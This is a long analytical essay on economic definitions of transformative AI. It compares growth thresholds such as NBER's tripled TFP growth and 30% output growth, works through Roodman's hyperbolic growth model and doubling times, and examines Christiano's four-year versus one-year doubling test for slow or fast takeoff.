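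"At least 3 to 5" is an odd minimum because it leaves open whether a fourfold increase is enough. It most naturally means that nothing below a threefold increase can qualify and that a fivefold increase should satisfy everyone. The paper lists three ways such growth might come about: AI could bring radically new products and production processes, make some inputs (above all cognitive labour) much less scarce, or lead to new kinds of economic organisation. None of these implies a threshold of three or five, so the numbers look like a judgement about what would be dramatic enough.

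*The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), a draft of the agenda from a year earlier, gives no figure of its own. It lists other people's proposals, including 30% output growth and the investor Vinod Khosla's test of AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. It argues against counting tasks because the set of tasks that people do keeps changing, and machines have probably taken over more than 80% of what workers did in 1800. It also argues that any one indicator is unlikely to have a sharp boundary, and favors watching many at once.

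TFP has one clear advantage over output as a measure of what AI contributes. Building data centres adds to output even if nobody finds a productive use for them, but it doesn't add to TFP, since the extra capital accounts for the extra output.

### From productivity to output

The threshold is hard to compare with the others until it becomes a rate of output growth. RAND, an American research organisation, divides growth in output per hour into better-quality labour, more capital for each hour worked, and TFP. Leaving aside the quality of labour, a standard way to write output is

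Y = A K^α L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labour, A is TFP and α is capital's share of income. In continuous growth rates, this becomes

g_Y = g_A + αg_K + (1 − α)g_L.

Over the long run, capital tends to grow as fast as output, because people invest a fairly steady share of what they produce. Setting g_K equal to g_Y and rearranging gives the growth of output per worker:

g_Y − g_L = g_A / (1 − α).

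With capital's share at one third, output per worker grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP. If TFP has historically grown by about 1% a year, the threshold is TFP growth of 3–5% a year. Output per worker would then grow by 4.5–7.5% a year and double every 10 to 16 years. If the workforce also grew by 1% a year, total output would grow by roughly 5.5–8.5%.

This calculation multiplies every rate by 1.5, so tripling TFP growth also triples the growth of output per worker. The answer therefore depends heavily on the historical average used. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) estimate that technology has made workers in the developed world about 2% more productive each year since the industrial revolution. Three to five times that rate is 6–10% a year.

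American productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but still much more slowly than this. Syverson (2026) puts the rate at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. Headline figures like this usually measure output per hour, in which case the formula implies TFP growth of about 1.5%, or less if the AI investment boom has made capital grow faster than output. Syverson thinks AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause of the acceleration, because it began when AI investment was still small and just after the pandemic had set off a surge in new businesses and job changes.

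If TFP growth tripled overnight, output per worker would at first grow by only 3.5% a year, because capital per worker would still be growing at its old pace of 1.5%. If TFP growth rose fivefold, the initial rate would be 5.5%. As investment caught up, growth would approach 4.5% in the first case and 7.5% in the second.

### When machines replace workers

The conversion assumes that capital keeps earning a third of income. If AI takes over work that people do now, more of the economy's income goes to the owners of machines, so capital's share, α, rises. The same growth in TFP then produces far more growth in output, because extra output can be used to build more machines but not to create more workers. The table uses the same formula, with a constant workforce and continuous growth rates.

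| Capital's share of income | Output growth with TFP growth of 1% | With 3% | With 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| 55% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| 95% | 20% | 60% | 100% |

The bottom row shows Trammell and Korinek's case in which machines can do everything people do and land earns 5% of income, much as in the model Davidson adapted from Hanson. Growth is more than thirteen times as fast as it was when capital earned a third of income, even if TFP still grows by only 1% a year. This economy would be within Cotra's 20–30% range but would fail the NBER test, because its TFP growth hasn't risen.

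Without land, the gap can be wider still. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines are perfect substitutes for workers, so that output is

Y = AK + BL.

Here A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year, and B is the productivity of a worker. Even if A never improves, the machines keep multiplying and output grows exponentially. Erdil and Besiroglu's model, in which technology also doesn't improve, is similar. TFP growth in these economies eventually falls to zero. A definition based on TFP growth, which most people would consider easier to meet, can therefore exclude the most explosive futures economists have modelled.

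This is surely unintended. One of the agenda's routes to transformative growth is that AI makes cognitive labour abundant, but in growth accounting a larger quantity of an input isn't a gain in productivity. Whether it appears as one depends on how statisticians measure the input. Suppose that better software lets the same servers do twice as much legal work. If statisticians record this as twice as much capital, TFP hardly changes. If they record no change in capital, the extra work appears as TFP growth. Two countries with identical AI could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because their statistical offices treat software differently.

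TFP may also respond late. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites the "productivity J-curve", which Erik Brynjolfsson himself developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Firms that adopt a new general-purpose technology first spend heavily on reorganising their work. Official statistics miss much of this investment, so measured productivity can look poor for years before it improves.

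### Growth of 15% by 2030

A year after the NBER agenda, Anton Korinek, the growth theorist Charles Jones and three colleagues used the word "transformative" for a scenario halfway to Davidson's threshold. Their paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), modelled the American economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, is a different person.

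In their model, output comes from a very large number of tasks, each done by a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The user chooses how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms adopt it, how much more productive it makes each task, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks it creates for people. AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, such as management and office work. People who lose these jobs have to look for others, often in fields such as construction, and some remain unemployed while they search.

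Tasks are poor substitutes for one another in this model, so the tasks AI can't do limit output. The model uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which corresponds to a ρ of −1 in the formula that Benjamin Jones and Davidson argued over. At that value, making half the economy infinitely productive would double output, a result between Jones's 50% gain and Davidson's fourfold increase.

The authors run three scenarios and attach no probabilities to them:

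- With modest change, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI, slightly more than the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate implies. Unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point.
- With substantial change, GDP is 8.3% higher. This resembles the forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023.
- With extreme change, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is 32% higher. Growth reaches 15% a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

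Growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 and is slower before then. Almost all of the 32% gain comes after 2027. If it were spread evenly over the four years from 2026, it would add only about seven percentage points a year. The model stops in 2030, so it can't show whether such growth would last.

The extreme scenario probably meets the NBER threshold too, though its growth rate alone isn't enough to show this. Suppose employment is constant and capital also grows by 15% a year. With capital earning 55% of income, TFP would grow by about 6.5%, more than five times its historical rate. But if a rush to build data centres made capital grow by 22%, TFP would grow by only about 3%, at the bottom of the range.

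Davidson's threshold would put the extreme scenario in the same category as the modest one, although life in the two would be very different. Nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed in the extreme scenario. Wages in cognitive jobs would be 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs would be 34% higher. A government that waited for 30% growth before preparing would be unprepared for these changes.

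Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the median answers through the model. The result was close to the substantial scenario, which adds about two percentage points a year to growth on average. That increase isn't enough to triple the growth of output per worker, although growth in 2030 itself could come close. So even the lower bar is above what a typical member of the public expects this decade.

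The model wouldn't be a fair test of the higher bars because it allows no rapid progress in robotics and leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. AI helps researchers in the model, but physical tasks hold their work back, and by 2030 the extra ideas have raised labour productivity by well under 1% in every scenario. The paper says that the model can't produce a singularity and probably understates AI's effects on innovation.

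### Tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, uses a longer simulation to show how wide the gap is between ordinary and explosive growth. It compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes people more productive but never fully replaces them. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job, including research, and people can make as many copies of them as their computers can run.

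Sytsma ran the model many times with different assumptions. On average, GDP grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World than in Tool World, but the median difference was 2.6 points. Agent World's growth averaged 4–6% a year, while Tool World gained only about 0.2 points over the growth expected without AI. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster than Agent World because the AI agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

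The gap between the mean and the median comes from a small number of runs with enormous growth. A steady advantage of 3.8 percentage points would make Agent World about twice as large as Tool World after 20 years, but in Sytsma's results it is about 3.6 times as large on average, and in some runs it is larger by several orders of magnitude. Where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points faster by 2045. The result also depends heavily on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support, which nobody knows yet.

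An average growth rate of 4–6% is around the bottom of the NBER range, while growth near 30% appears only in the extreme runs. Davidson's threshold would therefore put the typical Agent World in the same category as Tool World, unless its growth surged in the last few years. This would hide most of what Sytsma wanted to measure. He estimated that safety or other benefits would need to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for giving up Agent World. The estimate assumes that people have solved the safety problems and autonomous AI works as intended.

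### Growth without a cut-off

Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own, and they don't attach a number to this. Capital can't do this at present, because a factory with twice as many machines and the same number of workers produces much less than twice as much. Long-run growth depends on technology making workers more productive, which has kept both the growth rate and labour's share of income roughly constant in rich countries. Economists call these two regularities Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor.

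Trammell and Korinek then ask how the pattern of growth changes:

- If machines can replace workers and technology stands still, output grows exponentially, usually much faster than before.
- If the machines also keep improving, the growth rate itself rises and growth becomes super-exponential.
- If land or another fixed input always earns a small share of income, improving machines produce fast exponential growth instead.
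- If the economy can't do without some fixed input, and machines are a poor substitute for it, that input eventually stops growth from accumulating capital.

The effect on growth also depends on what AI automates. Machines that could do all production work would raise growth sharply under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone might not, because some research can't go faster no matter how many researchers work on it at once.

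This classification describes the cause of growth well but its speed poorly. In the first case, suppose people invest 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year. If each machine produces half a machine's worth of output in a year, the economy grows by about 5%. If each produces two machines' worth, it grows by about 42%. Both economies no longer follow the old pattern, but only the second passes Davidson's threshold, so a forecaster would still need a number to tell which had arrived.

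Under this definition, transformative AI could also come about without any breakthrough. If a robot that can do all human work is possible at some price, rising wages will eventually make it cheaper than hiring people. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth and a collapse in labour's share are likely at some point, even if there is no sign in current economic data that they are close.

### What each bar is for

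Not all economists set a low threshold. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) counts AI as transformative only if it can do every economically valuable task better than people. Growth could then rise towards the rate at which the world adds computing power, which the paper puts at 20–30% a year. This provides an economic reason for Cotra's range, but only if computing power becomes the main limit on production.

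The NBER agenda has a different purpose. An earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's paper, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, observed that most studies of AI by economists had dealt with its immediate and moderate effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wanted economists to look beyond those effects. Their questions include how to detect the early signs of a growth explosion and what the main bottlenecks to growth would be. Both questions are much less useful if the definition covers only worlds that are already growing by 30%. The lower threshold includes worlds where bottlenecks hold growth at 8%, which are particularly useful for studying those bottlenecks.

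The same three economists dropped the growth threshold when they organised a conference at Stanford in September 2025. In their introduction to the papers, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked contributors to assume that AI had become a "country of geniuses in a data center", Dario Amodei's phrase for millions of systems that think as well as the brightest people and much faster. They called this a "non-zero probability scenario", which is enough to justify research but not a forecast. Contributors could then work out how much growth would follow. Benjamin Jones, for instance, argued that physical experiments and regulation would limit it.

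A threshold of 5% would have been of little use to Karnofsky, who was choosing priorities for a funder. The world could reach 5% growth with stronger versions of existing technologies, and governments and ordinary charities already work on many of the problems that would follow, such as unemployment. Growth of 20–30% is much harder to reach without replacing people across most of the economy, so it is closer to the extreme cases that worried him.

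Some of the confusion arises because people use the word "transformative" for both kinds of change. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) objected that people used "transformative AI" ambiguously, and they proposed three levels of it. The middle level covers a pervasive rise in productivity like the one electricity brought, and the highest covers change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

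As a multiple of earlier growth, the NBER threshold falls between the two levels. Electricity wouldn't have met it, given the steady American growth that Clancy describes, but tripling or quintupling growth is less than the tenfold rise that came with industry. Measured in percentage points, as Benjamin Jones prefers, the threshold is as demanding as the industrial revolution. Growth in output per worker would have to rise by three to six points, and world growth rose by about three points with industry.

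## How do growth rates convert into doubling times when growth is speeding up?

At a constant 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. But in most scenarios where AI pushes growth that high, growth is still rising when it reaches 30%, so the economy has no single doubling time. Suppose output grows by 20% in one year, 25% in the next and 30% in the third. Output almost doubles over those three years. If growth then rises to 35% and 40%, output almost doubles again in the next two. At the end of the third year, the doubling time could reasonably be given as about three years, looking back, or about two years, looking ahead. The constant-rate figure of 2.6 years lies between them.

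The growth rate also becomes ambiguous, because a formula gives the rate at a moment, while statistical offices report growth over a period that has already ended. When growth is rising, the reported figure is lower than the current rate. The size of the gap depends on how quickly growth is accelerating, so calculating it requires assuming a particular growth path.

### Roodman's equation

The best-known candidate comes from the model that Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted to the history of world output. Without its random shocks and its small allowance for depreciation, the equation is

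g = sY^B,

where Y is world output, g is its continuous growth rate, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is constant and the ordinary conversion is exact. If B is positive, growth rises as output does.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (four million people living on $400 a year), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. If we round B to 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

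Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives an example of why a bigger economy might grow faster. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce twice as much, and the better technology doubles that again, so output rises to four. People can now invest four times as much, so the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one. That brings each input to six and output to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

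An earlier fit gives a similar value of B. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) found that world output between 1 CE and 1973 followed a "quadratic-hyperbolic" curve, which rises in proportion to one over the square of the time remaining before a fixed date. This curve corresponds to a B of exactly 0.5 in Roodman's equation. The agreement supports the shape of the curve, but the two fits aren't independent because they cover much of the same history.

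### How long each doubling takes

When output grows at rate g, the growth rate itself grows at rate Bg, because it is proportional to Y^B. In symbols, dg/dt = Bg². It follows that

d(1/g)/dt = −B,

so the reciprocal of the growth rate falls by 0.55 every year, whatever the rate is. When the reciprocal hits zero, growth is infinite. The time left before that happens is therefore

T = 1/(Bg).

At 30% annual growth, the continuous rate is ln 1.3, or 0.262. Its reciprocal is 3.81, and dividing by 0.55 gives 6.9 years.

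Each doubling of output multiplies g by 1.46 and divides T, the time left, by the same number. At 30% growth, T is 6.9 years. The next doubling reduces it to 4.7 years, so that doubling takes 2.2 years. The previous doubling reduced T from 10.1 years to 6.9, so it took 3.2 years. The constant-rate figure of 2.6 years is therefore too short for the previous doubling and too long for the next one.

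Each later doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, so the 2.2-year doubling is followed by doublings of 1.5, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5 years, and so on. This infinite series of doublings, including the 2.2-year one, takes a total of 6.9 years, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

For any B, the general formulas are

last doubling = (2^B − 1)/(Bg),

next doubling = (1 − 2^(−B))/(Bg).

When B is 0.55, the last doubling always took 1.22 times as long as the constant-rate formula implies, and the next will always take 0.83 times as long.

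| Annual growth rate at this moment | Growth over the past year | Last doubling (years) | Constant-rate doubling time | Next doubling (years) | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.0% | 28.5 | 23.4 | 19.5 | 61.5 |
| 10% | 9.7% | 8.9 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 19.1 |
| 20% | 19.0% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 27.8% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 79.9% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

When the instantaneous growth rate reaches 30%, output is about 28% higher than it was a year before. Growth over the past year reaches 30% about six months later. Official annual statistics lag further because they compare a whole year's average output with the previous year's average. If the year ended just as the instantaneous rate reached 30%, they would show growth of about 26%. These differences matter little for a forecast with a range of several decades, but the terms of a bet on whether growth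 reaches 30% by a certain date should specify which measure settles it.

The doubling times at 30% growth don't depend much on the value of B. Roodman's estimates of B for world output range from 0.43 to 0.63, depending on whether he starts in 10,000 BCE or a million years ago, and on whether he uses annual figures after 1950 or one per decade. Across that range, the last doubling took 3.1 to 3.3 years and the next takes 2.1 to 2.3 years. The time left before output becomes infinite varies more, from 6.1 to 8.9 years.

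When growth reaches 30%, the length of the last doubling is already on record, but the length of the next one is a forecast that assumes growth will keep accelerating. If growth instead stays at 30%, the next doubling will take 2.6 years, longer than forecast.

### When does a four-year doubling begin?

Some definitions state a doubling time instead of a growth rate. When growth is speeding up, the equivalent rate depends on whether the doubling time is measured forwards or backwards from a given date. Output that doubles in four years at a constant rate grows by 18.9% a year. On Roodman's path, growth is 15.5% when a four-year doubling starts and 23.5% when it ends. A forecaster who uses 18.9% for both will expect the doubling to start too late and end too early.

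The Effective Altruism Forum post *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* counts the doubling forward from the year transformative AI arrives. It quotes Cotra's explanation that if everyone who could profit from transformative AI uses it, the world economy will more than double within four years of its arrival. On the median path of Roodman's graph, measured with a ruler, output roughly doubles between 2037 and 2040, so the post dates transformative AI to about 2037.

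The reading from the graph was accurate. Roodman's median date for infinity is 2047, and the formula gives a doubling time of 3.2 years when ten years are left, in 2037. But Cotra's wording allows four years, and a four-year doubling begins when 12.6 years are left, in about 2034. Using a three-year doubling instead of a four-year one therefore shifts the answer by nearly three years, even with the same graph and definition.

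### From 20% to 30% in three years

Because 1/g falls by a fixed amount each year, the time it takes growth to rise from one continuous rate, g₁, to another, g₂, is

(1/g₁ − 1/g₂)/B.

On this path, growth takes (5.48 − 3.81)/0.55, or about three years, to rise from 20% to 30% a year. A forecaster who expects this path can therefore use either end of Cotra's 20–30% range and get almost the same date.

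The wait for growth to reach 20% is far longer. Under the formula, growth starting from today's 3% takes 51.5 years to reach 20% and 54.6 to reach 30%. For most of this time, growth is too slow to be called transformative. After the economy first doubles, which takes 19.5 years, growth is only 4.4%. After the second doubling, 33 years from the start, it is 6.5%. Three more doublings, which together take less than 20 years, bring it to 22%. By the time growth reaches 30%, the economy is 53 times its present size.

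The formula therefore gives 30% growth in about 2081 if growth is 3% in 2026, a wait of 55 years. If growth starts at 2%, the wait is 85 years, and if it starts at 3.5%, the wait is 46. The estimate of B has a smaller effect. With growth starting at 3%, the wait is 70 years at the low end of Roodman's range for B (0.43) and 48 years at the high end (0.63).

This path reaches 30% growth sooner than the 76 years in the earlier calculation. That calculation held growth constant during each doubling and then raised it by 40%. If growth rises continuously instead, the same 40% per doubling takes about 62 years to reach 30%. Using 46% instead of 40% shortens the time by another seven years.

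### Why Roodman's own date is so much earlier

Roodman's full model puts the median year for 30% growth in the 2040s, not the 2080s. The model's random shocks let growth take off early on some lucky paths, which might seem to explain the earlier date. The shocks do make a large difference over long periods. When Roodman ran the model 20 times from 10,000 BCE, growth exploded by 3000 BCE in one run and still hadn't by 5000 CE in others.

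But in this case the gap between the 2040s and the 2080s comes from the starting growth rate and has little to do with the shocks. The model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7.1%. Starting the smooth formula at that rate in 2020 gives 30% growth in about 2040 and infinity in 2046 or 2047, almost exactly the full model's median date for infinity.

The model starts so high because it predicts growth from the level of output alone and treats the recent shortfall in growth as random variation. In the equation, the forecast keeps the value of s that fits the last 12,000 years. Starting from 3% instead means cutting s by more than half and keeping B unchanged.

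There is good reason to doubt that the shortfall is luck. Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and comparing its prediction with actual output at that date. If the model were right, high and low observations would come in random order. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predicted range, and all four observations since 1990 were low. Because the errors came in long runs, a forecaster shouldn't expect the present run of low observations to end next year.

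It also means that the predicted date recedes as time passes. Suppose growth stays at 3% for another 23 years. Output doubles, so the model's predicted time until output becomes infinite falls from about 27 years to 18. Because the remaining time falls by only nine years while 23 years pass, the predicted date ends up about 14 or 15 years later. The Forum post found that the model's date had slipped in this way over the last few decades and compared it to the joke that fusion power is always 20 years away.

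On the other hand, the slow period might end suddenly. Roodman points out that other slowdowns in history each ended with a burst of innovation, and says it is hard to know whether this one is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause". If AI ended the slowdown, growth could jump back towards 7% or beyond, skipping the slow early doublings that take up most of the 55 years. The Forum post recommends moving the median date well back from the model's and widening the range around it, which seems right. The smooth path from 3% is a reasonable projection of gradual acceleration, but it leaves out the sudden change that many people expect from AI.

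### The growth-multiplier model

Davidson's variant, which he calls the growth-multiplier model, keeps the randomness but starts from the world's actual growth rate. Each time output has risen by a fixed factor, such as two, the model randomly draws a past period in which output rose by the same factor, then multiplies the growth rate by the ratio by which growth changed over that period.

A multiplier of 1.4 raises growth from 3% to 4.2%, while one of 0.8 lowers it to 2.4%. The next multiplier drawn applies to the new rate, so growth stays slow until a large enough multiplier raises it.

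The order of the draws therefore matters a lot. If one of the multipliers is exactly 1, growth stays the same for an extra doubling, which delays 30% growth by 23 years if it happens at 3% but by less than four years if it happens at 20%. Because the draws favour recent history, when growth hasn't accelerated much, delays while growth is still slow are fairly likely. These delays, and the fact that his model changes the growth rate in steps, help to explain why his median date is 2093, later than the smooth path's 2081.

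Davidson's model is the better of the two for forecasting from present conditions, but it requires choosing how heavily to weight recent history, and no choice is obviously correct. Giving all the weight to the past century would make explosive growth very unlikely, while weighting every doubling since 10,000 BCE equally would make it likely much sooner.

### Where the formula must fail

Every hyperbolic path breaks down before the date when it would reach infinity, because output can't be infinite. Roodman's fitted curve has world output at about $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, a 61-fold increase in nine years. Output then rises by about the same factor again in less than 11 months. Given output in 2019, the fitted model implies a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never reaches infinity, which Roodman doesn't treat as a real probability.

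Roodman suggests that several things missing from the equation would keep output from becoming infinite. The equation assumes that new ideas spread and pay off instantly, which may be close enough when the economy grows by 1% a year but not when it grows by 1% an hour. In his four-input example, where each round of investment takes a generation, output rises from 36 to 1,764 in the third round and keeps growing but never becomes infinite. The equation also leaves out the limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior, and it fixes the share of output that people invest, however much their circumstances change.

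When he added slowly recovering natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy still took off, about a thousand years sooner because resources had been building up. Then the boom exhausted them and output collapsed to zero. He hopes the collapse is unrealistic, not least because the simulated people don't respond to the shortage. But it shows that a model can reproduce the historical acceleration without output going to infinity.

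These limits probably apply at growth rates far above 30%, but hyperbolic growth can also end much earlier and for different reasons. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to about 2,000 years of world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved because people chose to have fewer children, not because of a physical limit.

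Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, interpreted the infinity in such curves as a sign of an abrupt change of regime. They estimated the critical date as 2052, give or take ten years. They noted that population growth had peaked about 80 years before that date, and concluded that the transition had already begun. On that view, we can infer from the curve's final date roughly when the old pattern must have ended, but very little about how fast things will be growing when it does. World output could leave Roodman's curve at 300% growth or at 10%, or it may have already left in the 1960s.

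## What does a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling test?

On Roodman's curve, world output doubles in four years well before it first doubles in one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, turned that order into a test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted a "slow takeoff", in which world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He also expected output to double in eight years before it doubled in two, and added "etc.", so the general rule is that output doubles in 4n years before it first doubles in n years.

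The test is about how gradually growth speeds up, not whether AI is transformative. An economy that doubles in a year is growing far faster than Cotra or Davidson require for transformative AI, whether or not a four-year doubling came first.

Christiano cared about the order because it affects how much warning people get. In a slow takeoff, people first build AI that raises growth to perhaps 50% a year, and they have years to react before anyone builds something much stronger. In a fast takeoff, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% with no period near 30%, and whoever builds the decisive system can overpower everybody else. Christiano therefore thought AI would change the world sooner in a slow takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a very abrupt takeoff, disputed this description in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on the essay and the argument that followed.

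"Slow" is relative here. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as cited in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries and moderate if it takes months or years. On Roodman's curve, about ten and a half years pass from the start of the four-year doubling to the end of the one-year doubling.

### Before it begins, or before it ends?

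Christiano's wording leaves open whether the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins, or only before it ends. The second reading makes the test almost impossible to fail. Suppose the world economy grows by 3% a year until the end of 2039 and then doubles during 2040. By mid-November 2040, output is already twice what it was four years earlier, so a four-year doubling finishes about seven weeks before the one-year doubling does. The economy would pass even though growth had jumped straight from 3% to 100% a year. It would pass in the same way whenever output had grown at all in the three years before the one-year doubling.

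AI Impacts uses the stricter reading, which is the only useful one. If growth never slows down, that reading only requires checking whether output at least doubled in the four years before the first one-year doubling began.

The forecasting site Metaculus has hosted questions on both versions of the test. *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) uses Christiano's phrase "before the first 1 year interval", so it has the same ambiguity. *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) compares when the two doublings finish, so on a literal reading almost any two-year doubling would pass.

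World output could also double in four years but never in one, for instance if growth peaked at 25%. On the most natural reading, Christiano's prediction comes true once the four-year doubling is complete, even if no one-year doubling follows. If growth never averages 18.9% a year over any four years, output doubles in neither period, and the prediction would be false even though no fast takeoff had occurred.

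This third outcome may explain an oddity in the Metaculus forecasts. At one point, forecasters gave a 57% chance that the four-year doubling would come first. They gave only a 43% chance that a four-year doubling would happen at all before 2050, a simpler question posed in Kiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020). A four-year doubling can't come first unless it happens, so the first forecast shouldn't exceed the second if both cover the same futures up to 2050.

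The numbers are consistent if the 57% applies only to futures in which output doubles that fast. If output doubles in one year, it has almost always doubled over a four-year period containing that year, so the 43% covers both kinds of takeoff. The chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 would then be 0.57 × 0.43, or about 25%, with about 18% for a fast takeoff and 57% for neither. The mismatch might also mean little, since 222 people answered one question and 92 answered the other.

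An economy could also pass the test just by recovering from a disaster, unless forecasters compare output with its previous peak, as Erdil and Besiroglu do. When Christiano suggested a bet on 10% growth, Yudkowsky raised a similar problem, citing the rebound from the pandemic.

### Why smooth acceleration passes

On a hyperbolic curve, where the growth rate is proportional to Y^B, the result depends only on B. Each doubling of output divides the time left before the formula reaches infinity by q = 2^B. A doubling that begins with T years left therefore ends with T/q years left. If it lasts n years, then

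n = T − T/q,

so it begins with nq/(q − 1) years left and ends with n/(q − 1) years left.

The four-year doubling ends with 4/(q − 1) years left, and the one-year doubling begins with q/(q − 1) years left. The economy passes the test if

4/(q − 1) ≥ q/(q − 1),

which means that q is at most 4 and B is at most 2. The gap between the two doublings is (4 − q)/(q − 1) years.

| B | Four-year doubling ends (years before infinity) | One-year doubling begins (years before infinity) | Gap (years) |
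|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| 0.55 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.6 |

At Roodman's value of about 0.55 for B, roughly five and a half years separate the two doublings. In that time, output grows more than sixfold and annual growth rises from 23.5% to 78%. Growth would fail the test only if B exceeded 2, which is more than three times Roodman's highest estimate, 0.63. When B is exactly 2, each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before, which is the ratio Christiano chose.

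On a hyperbolic curve, asking whether an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling gives the same result as the main test, because every interval is twice as long. The two tests can disagree if the trend breaks. Suppose growth jumps overnight from 3% to 50%, stays there for two years, and then jumps to 100%. A year and a half of 50% growth is enough to complete a four-year doubling, so the economy passes the main test. But it fails the companion test, because the first two-year doubling begins shortly before the jump to 50%, when output has grown by only about 27% over the previous eight years. The main test can therefore miss even a very large jump if the growth rate then levels off for a while before reaching 100%.

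### Two failures in prehistory

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined whether a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. It took estimates of world output from Wikipedia, mostly from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, it calculated how long output had taken to double. It then checked whether, before that doubling began, output had ever doubled in at most four times as long.

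AI Impacts found two apparent failures. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. AI Impacts was less sure of this second case because the records are sparse. Before 10,000 BC, output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and it needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double. At that pace, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

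The industrial revolution passes the test because growth rose over several centuries. An earlier doubling, in the 300 years after 1300, nearly fails. Output hadn't doubled over the 1,200 years before 1300, partly because it fell between 1100 and 1300. The doubling passes only because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. A much faster repeat of the industrial revolution would therefore count as a slow takeoff, while a similar repeat of the agricultural revolution would count as a fast one.

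Nobody measured world output in 4000 BC, so the early figures come mainly from population estimates and the assumption that income per head hardly changed. The two failures therefore mostly reflect faster population growth after farming began in about 9000 BC, and better archaeological evidence could change them.

Changing the dates within that period wouldn't remove both failures, though. If output doubled between 8000 and 4000 BC, the next doubling would pass, because the one before it took only 4,000 years. But the doubling from 8000 to 4000 BC would fail, because the one before it would have to take at most 16,000 years, and AI Impacts' figures imply 45,000. Both failures would disappear only if output had also grown much faster before farming than these estimates suggest.

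The history matters because Christiano later said he chose four years and one year to set a threshold beyond any plausible historical precedent, and he has given no other reason. After someone told him about the AI Impacts results, he accepted that he had been wrong about this, and said a fast takeoff would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. He couldn't remember exactly how he had picked the number, but thought he had probably looked at the same data. He also suspected that future revisions to the data would make the ancient accelerations look more gradual.

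No theory makes a ratio of four special. A ratio of three would lower the limit on B to 1.58, and a ratio of five would raise it to 2.32. Roodman's curve would pass the test with any ratio above about 1.5.

### When AI output triples every year

Steady progress in AI doesn't guarantee steady acceleration in world output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an online post, describes an economy split into a part driven by AI and everything else. The AI part could grow smoothly for years and still be too small to affect total output much until just before it overtook the rest.

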